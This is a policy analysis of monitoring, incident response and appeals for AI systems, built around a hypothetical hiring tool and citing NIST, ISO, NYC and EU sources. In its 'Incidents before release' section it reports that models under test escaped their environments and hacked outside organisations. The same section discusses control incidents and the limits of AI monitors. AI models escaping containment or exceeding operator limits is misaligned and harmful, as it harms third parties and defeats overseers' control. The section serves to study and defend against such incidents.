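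An auditor could test the team itself with something like the student experiment, giving it a proposal that contains eight known problems and counting how many it finds before it sees the answers. The organisation could then recruit to fill any gaps, such as a missing lawyer or recruiter, or deal with a manager who discourages objections. With only eight problems, however, the test would identify only a team that misses nearly everything, so it could not be used to rank teams. An auditor would need roughly 300 problems for each team to distinguish reliably between one that rejects 65 per cent of risky features and one that rejects 54 per cent, which is about the gap in the student study.

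The best choice therefore differs between the four meanings. A standard has to address independence through rules about who is on the team, because a developer's favourable report on their own tool is suspect even when it is correct. For disciplines, a standard can require the organisation to show that somebody competent has dealt with each major question, such as whether the tool complies with employment law, without specifying how many specialists the team needs.

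The standard should require the organisation to involve people with experience of the setting before it fixes the system's purpose and inputs, and to record their objections and what it did in response. This goes further than Map 1.2, which calls only for a record that they took part. An auditor who finds that ten meetings with returning workers led to no change in the design should ask why, although the design may already have been good.

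The evidence supports setting requirements for a system's results rather than for the team's demographic makeup. A standard can require tests of how the system treats different groups, and an explanation of how the organisation chose which groups to test. Fairness in employment or an expectation of better discussions can be good reasons to want a demographically mixed team, but the experiments so far don't show that such a team will produce a less biased system.

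## Monitoring after release

An AI system can get worse after release without anyone changing its code, because the people it is used on can change. Suppose the imaginary employer's hiring tool misjudges 4 per cent of applicants without career gaps and 24 per cent of those with them. If 5 per cent of applicants have gaps, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 24 = 5 per cent. If a year of layoffs raises the share with gaps to 15 per cent, the overall rate rises to 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 24 = 7 per cent, even though the tool still assesses each applicant in the same way.

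Engineers call this data drift. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, lists it among the unintentional ways AI fails, alongside discrimination and user error. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes, for example when a job that used to involve writing reports turns into checking reports that software has written.

People also change systems and their uses on purpose. When a developer updates a model, the old test results no longer apply to it. Recruiters might start using a hiring tool to decide promotions, even though nobody tested it for that.

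Some harms are too rare for a test to catch. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one example, and the developer would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance. If the chatbot then has a million conversations a month, it will give dangerous advice in about 100 of them.

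In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency says the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. Because the proof concerns security, it is a better argument for watching for attackers than for tracking a hiring tool's error rate.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring is a loop in which the organisation chooses signals, collects outcomes, sets a threshold for action, investigates when a signal crosses it, corrects or withdraws the system, and reports what happened.

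The figures that are easiest to collect are available the same day. They include how many applicants have career gaps, how the scores are distributed, what share of each group reaches the shortlist and how often recruiters overrule the tool. These figures can show that something has changed, but not whether the tool is making more mistakes. The employer needs data on outcomes to judge that, such as how well the people it hired are doing after a year. Complaints also provide evidence and may arrive sooner.

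The employer should set the threshold before it sees the data and write down who has to act when a signal crosses it. That person then needs to know whether the software or the applicants changed. A simple check is to rerun a fixed set of old applications through the tool. If the scores are different, the software has changed, perhaps through an update the vendor didn't announce. If they are the same, the cause is probably the applicants or the job.

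The employer can then ask for a corrected model, go back to the previous version, limit what recruiters use the tool for, or suspend it. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that handles customers' security incidents, advises organisations to document in advance how a system degrades and what drift looks like, and to work out which parts they can isolate without breaking everything else. Correcting the tool does nothing for applicants it has already rejected, so the employer also has to decide whether to reopen their cases.

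The last step, reporting, can mean two things. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses "incident reporting" for a formal notification to a designated government body and "information sharing" for the continuous exchange of safety lessons among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An organisation could share many such lessons without ever admitting to a particular failure.

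Manage 4.1 in NIST's framework calls for organisations to carry out monitoring plans that include input from users, appeals, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement. Under Manage 4.3, organisations should tell the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and should follow and document a process for tracking and recovering from them. Neither outcome specifies what to measure, what result should prompt action or how often to check, so an employer that looked at one accuracy figure a year could claim to have achieved Manage 4.1.

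ISO/IEC 42001 covers the same work in several controls. The guidance for control A.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) recommends checking performance on live data and warns about drift. Control A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use, and an investigator can do very little without them. Control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. That plan could leave out the applicants, whom Manage 4.3 would probably include.

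Unlike these controls, clause 9.1 is compulsory for conformity. It requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when. But the clause is about the management system, so an employer could arguably satisfy it with figures on training courses and overdue audits.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the tool's normal error rate is 5 per cent and the employer wants to know if it rises to 7 per cent. Some months will have more errors than others by chance, so the employer needs enough cases to tell a real rise from bad luck. The usual formula for the number of cases is:

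n = [a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal rate (0.05) and p₁ is the higher rate (0.07). Setting a to 1.96 means the employer will tolerate a false alarm 5 per cent of the time in a two-sided test, and setting b to 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. The top of the fraction is (0.427 + 0.215)², or about 0.412, and the bottom is 0.02², or 0.0004, which gives about 1,030 cases.

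The employer would expect 51 or 52 errors in 1,030 cases and would investigate if it found 66 or more. A two-sided test also flags an unusually low number, which can mean that somebody has stopped recording errors.

This calculation assumes that the employer knows the normal rate exactly. If it must estimate that rate from an earlier batch of the same size, it needs about 2,210 cases in each batch. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. An employer that tests a new batch every month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year, even if the error rate never changes. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, it needs a stricter threshold and about 1,760 cases a month.

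A rise in errors that affects only one group is much harder to detect. If the group makes up 5 per cent of applications, the employer would need about 20,600 applications to get 1,030 from that group, which would take just over two years at 10,000 applications a year. If it monitored only the overall error rate, which would rise from 5 to 5.1 per cent, it would need about 375,000 applications, or more than 37 years' worth. Monitoring under a standard that doesn't require a breakdown by group could therefore miss this kind of harm almost entirely.

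### When nobody learns the right answer

All these numbers require cases with known outcomes, and the employer has very few of those. It hires 100 of its 10,000 applicants and never finds out how well the other 9,900 would have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. A lender has the same problem with people it refuses, and a court with defendants it detains.

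Suppose five of the 100 people hired turn out to be bad choices. The tool's error rate across all applicants could be as low as 0.05 per cent, if none of the 9,900 rejected applicants could have done the job well, or as high as 99.05 per cent, if all of them could have. The true rate is surely between these extremes, but the employer can't narrow it down from its records.

Waiting for more records of the same kind won't help, because a penalty for career gaps causes wrongful rejections and the records contain only people the employer accepted. A harsher penalty may even make the tool look better in these records, since the few people with gaps who still get through will tend to be exceptional.

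The employer could get better evidence by randomly picking 200 of the 9,500 applicants the tool rejected and interviewing them along with the other candidates, without telling the interviewers which are which. If 300 of the 9,500 rejections were wrong, the sample would contain about six of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 0.2 per cent. Interviewers make mistakes too, so this would measure the tool against their judgement and not against performance in the job, but it is still far better than having no evidence about rejected applicants.

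For a quicker check that needs no outcome data, the employer can copy real applications, remove the career gaps from the copies, and compare the two sets of scores. This would expose the fault in an afternoon, but only if somebody thought to test for career gaps.

### Who watches, who pays and who can switch it off

Of the four kinds of organisational requirement, monitoring is the least disputed, mainly because organisations can measure so much of it. An auditor can check an error rate, a sample size or the date of an alarm much as they would check a test result. ITI told NIST in 2022 that "continuous monitoring should underpin post-market governance". It also wanted the framework to have a separate Respond function for breaches, failing models and unexpected harm. ITI feared that organisations would underrate the need for an incident plan if NIST left the subject inside the Manage function,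 where it remains.

However, the measurements don't show who should do the monitoring. The developer of a hiring tool and the employer that deploys it usually have different information and different powers.

| Task | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| See inputs and scores | Only if the tool runs on its servers or customers share data | Yes, for its own applicants |
| Learn outcomes | Rarely | Only for people it hires or reviews |
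| Compare results across customers | Yes, if they share data | No |
| Change the model | Yes | Usually not |
| Stop its use | For every customer, if it controls access | For its own applicants, if it has a fallback |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a sensible rule for dividing such tasks. An organisation should take on those for which it has enough information and capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. By this rule, the employer should collect outcomes and the developer should pool them. One employer with 412 known outcomes would have about 21 cases from the small group, too few to draw any conclusion. Fifty such employers would have 20,600 outcomes between them, enough to detect the rise in that group.

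The rule doesn't determine who pays for the reviews. An employer that reviews 200 rejections pays the full cost of evidence that also helps the developer's other customers, so each customer has a reason to wait for another to do it. The developer could solve this by offering a discount to customers who review rejections, or by paying for the reviews and raising the price for everyone. A standard could require the contract to specify who pays, but leave the choice to the parties.

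It is also unclear who should be able to switch the system off. The employer can act quickly on weak evidence because only its own recruitment suffers if it is wrong. A developer that disables the tool disrupts all fifty employers, but may be the only one that can see the problem. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, the NIST framework recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" in the worst cases, such as when severe harm is actually occurring. Most drift is less severe, and someone has to decide whether a rise from 5 to 7 per cent is bad enough to switch the system off.

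### Incidents before release

Monitoring that starts only after release can miss harm that models cause during testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing escaped from their test environments and hacked real organisations. The affected parties were therefore not customers who had agreed to use the models. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred, a range wide enough to suggest that the monitoring was poor.

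*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Monitoring therefore has to start as soon as a system can affect anyone outside the organisation.

US agencies responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure. Their document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

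1. Prepare: build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
2. Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work.
3. Respond: collect and analyse evidence, and shut down undesired activity.
4. Recover: strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
5. Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly.

These stages resemble the loop for the hiring tool, but the signals are different. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. For example, an agent might break into another company's server to finish a task. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. Counting near-misses helps an organisation learn faster, because serious incidents should be rare.

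The practices go further than most guidance in involving outsiders. Organisations should create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents, coordinate with those parties, and notify the government. The reporting channels make sense because the victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does. But Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some force because a developer can coordinate with a company its model hacked without paying for the damage. The practices are also voluntary, so the hacked company may never hear about the break-in.

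Agents are difficult to monitor because they produce so much material. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test. The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. Humans can't read everything, but they can plant records of known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the monitor misses. If it misses 20 of 100 planted records, a lack of alerts about the real ones is only weak evidence that they contain no misbehaviour.

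The guidance also recommends that senior executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This makes a containment practice a governance provision, much like the authority to stop a release.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to deployers. In its announcement, however, NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. That would help the rejected applicants little, because the hiring tool stays within the limits its operator set when it marks people down for career gaps. The 300 wrongful rejections are therefore not a control incident. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident would cover them only if the employer had broken the law or its own security rules.

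### The gaps NIST found

NIST has taken a wider view elsewhere. On 2 November 2026 it published Internal Report 8621, about a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. Malfunction would presumably include the hiring tool.

The work began with the AI Action Plan, in which the White House also told NIST to remove diversity from its framework. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's request for AI to become part of existing incident response practice in government and business. The current administration therefore objects to some organisational provisions but wants more of others.

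NIST identifies several areas for future work:

- updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and who is responsible for what

Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST last revised SP 800-61 in 2025. AI has therefore outpaced even a recent document. The last item on the list matters most for the scope of standards. It means that the division of work between developers and deployers is still unsettled more than five years after NIST first asked the public about monitoring.

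Organisations seem to be behind as well. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that few have updated their response plans for AI incidents, and Saul makes the same point in a talk abstract published by NIST (2026). Hengesbaugh is a lawyer who advises companies on data and cybersecurity, and Saul works for a cloud provider, so both see a lot of organisations, but neither gives a figure. A survey in which researchers inspected the plans would be more convincing.

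### Privacy, cost and models nobody can recall

Monitoring requires records about people, and checking for bias can require the details they are least willing to disclose. Logs of chatbot conversations may contain private medical or financial details. Organisations can avoid some of this disclosure by sharing counts instead of records. For example, each employer using a hiring tool could send its developer a monthly table of cases and errors by group, without names. But if a group has only one applicant that month, the table describes that person. The employer can combine several months to hide individuals, but it will then notice problems later.

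The time needed for review is a more serious objection for small firms. If reviewing a case takes 15 minutes, 1,030 cases take about 260 hours. But a firm can look only for large changes. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 185 cases, or 46 hours. The firm would miss smaller rises, which may be acceptable when the stakes are low.

Like BSA, ITI objected to covering every AI system and wanted organisations to choose which ones to include. If they could choose without restriction, an employer could leave out a hiring tool because it is expensive to monitor. A standard could let organisations exclude systems but require them to give reasons based on the possible harm to other people.

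BSA's point that developers of general-purpose tools may not know what customers do with them applies to monitoring too. A developer may see the text that an employer sends to its model without knowing that the model's answer kept an applicant from getting an interview. ITI argued that deployers have much more control in such cases. That is a good reason to make the employer responsible for outcomes, but the developer can still watch for misuse, accept reports and warn every customer when one of them finds a fault. Contracts can require customers to send those reports.

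These methods work much less well for openly released models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see how people use the model, withdraw copies or force anyone to install an update. Deployers can still monitor their own use, and the developer can collect public reports of failures and publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. The developer therefore has to find more of the problems before open release. Staged release, which Barrett and colleagues list among their risk controls, can help. The developer first offers the model through a service it controls and watches for failures for several months before deciding whether to release it openly.

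## Complaints, appeals and remedies

Monitoring might eventually show the employer that its hiring tool wrongly rejected 300 people, but that wouldn't get them interviews. They would need redress, the whole process from a complaint or appeal to a corrected decision or other remedy.

A report is how someone tells the organisation about a problem, such as a suspicion that its hiring tool penalises career gaps. An appeal is a request to change a particular decision. A remedy is what a person receives when the decision turns out to be wrong, such as an interview, an apology or money.

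An organisation can provide any one of these without the others. The employer could use a report to fix the tool without replying to the person who sent it. It could uphold an appeal in June about a job it filled in April, too late for the applicant to get an interview. It could also find the fault itself and interview all 300, giving them a remedy without their having to ask.

### Seven steps, and how each one fails

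One of the 300 might be an accountant who spent five years caring for a parent. To contest the rejection, the accountant first needs **notice** that software took part in it. The accountant may miss a notice buried in a privacy policy, or may not get one because the employer decides that its software doesn't count. New York City requires employers to tell candidates about hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other factors, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may not have to notify anyone.

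Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students searched the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, for up to 30 minutes each, and found 12 notices. Many of the other employers may not use such tools, but an applicant can't tell which ones do.

The accountant also needs a specific reason for the decision, such as "the tool deducted points for a gap from 2019 to 2024". The accountant can then reply that the gap is irrelevant or the dates are wrong, which isn't possible with a reason like "We had many strong candidates". The ACLU (2022) warned NIST that organisations can manipulate explanations to the disadvantage of affected people, especially when whoever deploys a system also writes the explanations. It wanted people who receive explanations to also be able to opt out without penalty, correct inaccurate data and contest the decision.

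A **channel** is a form, address or phone line that reaches somebody. An address nobody reads may be worse than none, because the employer hears no complaints and can assume there are no problems.

**Standing** is permission to use the channel. A software vendor's support desk serves the employers that pay for the product, so it might turn the accountant away. Rules on standing also determine whether a union or a carers' charity can complain on behalf of many applicants. This matters because a group may notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

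The next step is **review** by someone with the power to change the result. A reviewer who runs the same application through the same tool will probably get the same score, and one who has to clear forty cases an hour will do little better. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications of large language models and found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews a decision, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

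The remedy has to arrive while it is still useful. If the job is no longer available, the employer could guarantee the accountant an interview for the next similar vacancy. A letter admitting the mistake would be welcome but wouldn't help much.

The last step is **correction for others**. If the accountant wins but the tool stays the same, 299 people remain wrongly rejected and next year's applicants face the same fault. The employer has to look for similar cases and reopen them.

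Failures at different steps multiply. Suppose only 10 per cent of wrongly rejected people receive notice, and each of the next five steps works for 90 per cent of those who reach it. About 6 per cent of wrongly rejected people would then get a remedy (0.1 × 0.9⁵). Making the other five steps perfect would raise this to 10 per cent, but giving notice to half of those wrongly rejected would raise it to about 30 per cent. An employer in this position should improve its notices before spending money on a better review panel.

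### What the standards ask for

ISO 10002, a general guideline on handling complaints about products and services, is a useful comparison for the AI standards. ISO last revised it in 2018.

| Step | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 10002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Measure 2.8 (transparency), with no set duty to notify | Guidance on A.8.2, for users | Publicity for the complaints process |
| Reason | Measure 2.9 (explaining models and outputs) | No specific control | Telling complainants the decision on their complaint |
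| Channel | Measure 3.3 | A.8.3 (adverse impacts), A.3.3 (concerns) | An accessible process, free of charge |
| Standing | End users and affected communities | Interested parties | Mainly customers |
| Review | Manage 4.1 ("appeal and override") | None for individual decisions | Objective investigation |
| Remedy | None specified | None specified | Examples such as refunds, apologies and compensation |
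| Correction for others | Manage 4.2 and 4.3 | Clause 10.2 (corrective action) | Analysis of recurring complaints |

NIST's framework comes closest to providing for appeals against AI decisions, but the Playbook treats appeals mostly as data. Under Measure 3.3, NIST suggests that organisations analyse the type, rate and results of appeals, and measure how many people know they can give feedback. None of the suggested actions covers what a successful appellant should receive. Under Measure 3.2, NIST lists "recourse mechanisms for faulty AI system outputs" alongside bug bounties as ways to track risks that are hard to measure. Manage 4.1 includes appeal and override in the monitoring plan, but NIST's suggested actions there don't explain how either should work.

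ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on A.3.3 includes protection from reprisals, so it would help a worried tester inside the company more than it would help the accountant. The accountant counts as an interested party under A.8.3, because the standard's definition includes people affected by an organisation's decisions, but that control provides only a way to report.

Clause 10.2 comes closest to requiring a remedy. When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, it must correct the failure and deal with the consequences. A wrong rejection is not in itself such a failure, but ignoring the accountant would probably count as one if the employer had committed in its own procedures to reconsider any rejected applicant who asked.

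ISO 10002 describes the process in much more detail. The organisation should acknowledge a complaint, investigate it, respond, and tell a complainant who rejects the answer what other options exist. But these are recommendations, written with customers in mind. The first edition, in 2004, expressly excluded employment disputes. The accountant isn't a customer of the employer, and most people whom lenders refuse or police software flags aren't customers either.

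None of the three documents requires a remedy, but an organisation that adopts one of them can go further. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of the state's policy on using AI, cites Manage 4.1 and adds that, for some higher-risk uses, users must have a way to take a problem to a person who will review it and reply. That turns an optional outcome into a rule for state agencies, although the reply could still be a refusal.

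### Eight criteria from human rights

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a stricter test. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for complaint processes outside the courts. The last applies only to processes that companies run or take part in.

| Criterion | What it would mean for the accountant | Closest match in the two AI standards |
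|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Applicants have reason to trust the process, and someone answers for its fairness | ISO guidance on investigating concerns, in part |
| Accessible | The accountant knows about the process and can get help using it | NIST suggests measuring awareness |
| Predictable | The employer states the steps, time limits and possible outcomes | None |
| Equitable | The accountant can get the information and advice needed to argue the case | NIST's questions about information for outsiders |
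| Transparent | The accountant hears about progress, and the employer publishes results | NIST suggests analysing results, not publishing them |
| Rights-compatible | The outcome respects human rights, including equal treatment | None on the outcomes of complaints |
| A source of continuous learning | The employer uses the case to prevent others | Measure 3.3, Manage 4.2; clause 10.2 |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Applicants have a say in how the process works | Govern 5.1 and Manage 4.2, in part |

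The match is best on learning, which benefits the organisation as well as future applicants, and worst on predictability and outcomes, which matter most to someone deciding whether to complain. An employer could fix much of this by explaining on one page of its website who will review an appeal, how long it will take and what remedies the applicant can get.

### Two complaints in two years

Enforcement of New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, depends on complaints. Employers that use certain hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

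The department had received only two complaints about such tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told a caller to send the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

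Lost calls can't be the main reason so few complaints arrived. If three in four complaints were lost and two arrived, people made about eight. In a city the size of New York, that still suggests that hardly anyone knew they had something to complain about, or thought complaining was worth the trouble. The Comptroller recommended research into why complaints were so rare, and the department declined.

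The low number of complaints was a poor guide to how common problems were. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included clearer instructions and better tracking of complaints.

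Even full compliance might not help the accountant. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a research paper on the law, the required audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. The paper therefore uses the term "disparate impact audit" rather than the law's "bias audit". A penalty for career gaps would show up only if it lowered women's scores enough.

The city may be getting stricter. A council bill from May 2026 would create an office with an online portal to receive complaints about AI. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has more money and staff. That warning covers consumer and worker protection generally, so hiring software may not be a high priority.

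### Twelve appeals in a hundred

Good figures on appeals against AI decisions are scarce. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that technical researchers measure errors and bias, but governance researchers do not measure oversight or redress. The best figures come from fields where AI makes or supports some decisions and the law requires appeals to be counted.

Medicare Advantage is private insurance that Americans can choose in place of standard Medicare, the government's health cover mainly for older people. Insurers require approval in advance for much of the more expensive care, and some use AI to review the requests. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Of those denials, 11.5 per cent were appealed, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7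 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered. The data do not separate requests reviewed with AI from the rest.

About 12 of every 100 denials lead to an appeal, and nobody reviews the other 88. If 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, they show that about 10 of the 100 denials were wrong.

If all 88 unreviewed denials were correct, the insurers were wrong 9.6 times in 100, and if none were, they were wrong 97.6 times. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the 88 is likely below 80 per cent. But if it exceeds about 11 per cent (9.6 ÷ 88), those denials contain more mistakes than the appeals uncovered. At 20 per cent, they would contain 17.6 mistakes, nearly twice as many.

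An organisation therefore can't cite a small number of appeals as evidence that its system works. These patients knew about the denial, and each had a provider who had ordered the care. Job applicants usually have neither advantage, so probably far fewer than 12 in 100 of them would appeal.

The 80 per cent reversal rate may overstate insurers' errors, since KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked documents. Insurers' rates range from 51 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, only 28.7 per cent of appeals succeeded in 2022. A standard should not set a target for the reversal rate, because a high rate can come from careless first decisions or generous reviewers, and a low one from careful first decisions or reviewers who uphold every denial.

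A better requirement would be to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If 20 per cent of them were wrong, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about 6 percentage points of the true rate, which is close enough to tell a minor problem from a serious one.

Appeals alone are also a weak deterrent. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 treatments worth $1,000 each, faces 12 appeals and loses all of them. It pays $12,000 and keeps $88,000. It would keep less only if a successful appeal required it to look for similar cases, or if a regulator or court penalised it for the other 88 denials.

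### Outside reviewers in Europe

An insurer that hears an appeal is reviewing its own decision, but the EU's Digital Services Act lets people take disputes with social media platforms to certified outside bodies. These disputes typically concern a deleted post, a suspended account or abusive content that a platform refused to remove. Automated systems do much of this moderation, although the disputes also include decisions made by people.

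Platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The outside bodies overturned 52 per cent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People who go to a second body may have better cases, so the higher rate doesn't prove that outside bodies are fairer. The 30 per cent is also an average across very different complaints. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that the success rate of internal complaints in its investigation fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 7.2 per cent in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament.

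Reversal rates can also overstate how often platforms moderate badly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In the roughly 2,900 cases where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Including these defaults would raise the reversal rate to 88 per cent, but most of the reversals would reflect missing evidence rather than bad moderation.

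The problem was worst for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned about 35 per cent of those it reviewed. A default victory is often worth little, because the outside bodies' decisions do not bind platforms. The centre says frustrated users write to it every week. The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, and an employer in the accountant's case might have filled the job by then.

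*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, issued its decisions. The final result matched the body's decision in nearly 90 per cent of cases at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent at Meta.

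Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Platforms pay for the proceedings and users decide whether to bring them, which gives a body like this some reason to please users. That could inflate its reversal rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the same body gets results at one company and not at another. That difference probably comes from how willing each company is to cooperate, and from differences in the cases.

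Some disputes took less work to resolve. In 35.8 per cent of the cases User Rights completed, the platform reversed its own decision at the start, when it had the chance to read the user's explanation. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. An employer could likewise have a recruiter read the accountant's explanation before anybody convenes a panel.

### The case against including redress

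An internal appeal can deal with small cases that would otherwise go unaddressed. Few people will sue over one missed interview, and New York's experience shows that a regulator may receive few complaints. Opponents can argue that redress is a job for courts and regulators, which have legal authority and can compel a losing company to pay. An internal appeal should add to people's legal rights, so an employer should not make applicants give up the right to sue in exchange for a review.

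A company's lawyers may worry more about liability. A complaints log can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a reversed decision can look like an admission of fault. US employment law suggests that a procedure can also protect the company, though this has drawbacks. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces the spread of grievance procedures for discrimination complaints. Personnel professionals promoted these procedures as a defence against lawsuits, and employers adopted them partly to show they were obeying the law. Courts then came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims. The employer must have taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, for example through a complaints procedure, and the employee must have unreasonably failed to use that procedure.

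A procedure can earn this legal credit whether or not it helps the people who complain, which gives organizations a reason to decouple the formal procedure from what happens in practice. Edelman and colleagues studied why the procedures spread and how courts treated them, so their work doesn't show that the procedures were shams. But it suggests that an AI standard should require more than the existence of a complaints channel. An auditor who counts appeals and reversals should also check what the successful appellants received.

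Applicants could also abuse an appeals process or overwhelm it. In the earlier estimate, telling every applicant about the hiring tool would bring 950 complaints, only 30 of them from people rejected because of the fault. A reviewer who judged 90 per cent of cases correctly would reverse 27 of those 30 rejections but also wrongly reverse 92 of the other 920, so fewer than a quarter of the successful appeals would be justified.

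This is less alarming than it looks, because a mistaken reversal leads only to one unnecessary interview for the employer. A lender that mistakenly reverses a refusal could lose the whole loan, so it would need stronger evidence to change a decision. Applicants can also use AI to write appeals, which makes the number of appeals a bigger problem than it used to be. The employer can limit each person to one appeal per decision and group similar appeals, which would also make a common fault easier to spot.

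The hardest objection to answer is that a company handling complaints about itself is judging its own case. The official commentary on Principle 31 accepts this and recommends that companies seek agreed solutions through dialogue and have an independent third party decide any dispute that needs a ruling. The European figures show the limits of that solution, since an independent reviewer may have no power over the result, while a manager inside the company has that power but is not independent.

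An organisation can combine the two by promising in advance either to follow an outside reviewer's decision or to publish its reasons for refusing. The reviewer would need to hear only appeals that the organisation's own staff had already rejected, which would keep the cost down. Small firms could share a reviewer through a trade association, as they do other services.

### When the employer didn't build the tool

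The accountant applied to the employer and may never learn who developed the software, so the employer should provide the notice, the channel, the review and the remedy. Like BSA, CDT (2024) told NIST that whoever assesses a general-purpose model usually can't see how customers will use it. Its developer would therefore be poorly placed to decide whether the employer should have interviewed the accountant.

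The employer may not know why the tool gave a low score, and the developer may refuse to explain because it considers the method a trade secret. But a recruiter can still review the application by ignoring the score and reading the application afresh. A standard could make this the default whenever the employer can't get a meaningful explanation, so that a dispute with the developer doesn't hold up the appeal.

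To correct the problem for other people, the employer needs the developer, which usually controls the model. More than one company may be involved. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider of a language model from the integrator that builds a product on it, the deployer that uses the product and those who oversee its use. A complaint about career gaps might have to pass from the employer to the integrator and then to the provider before reaching someone who could fix the cause.

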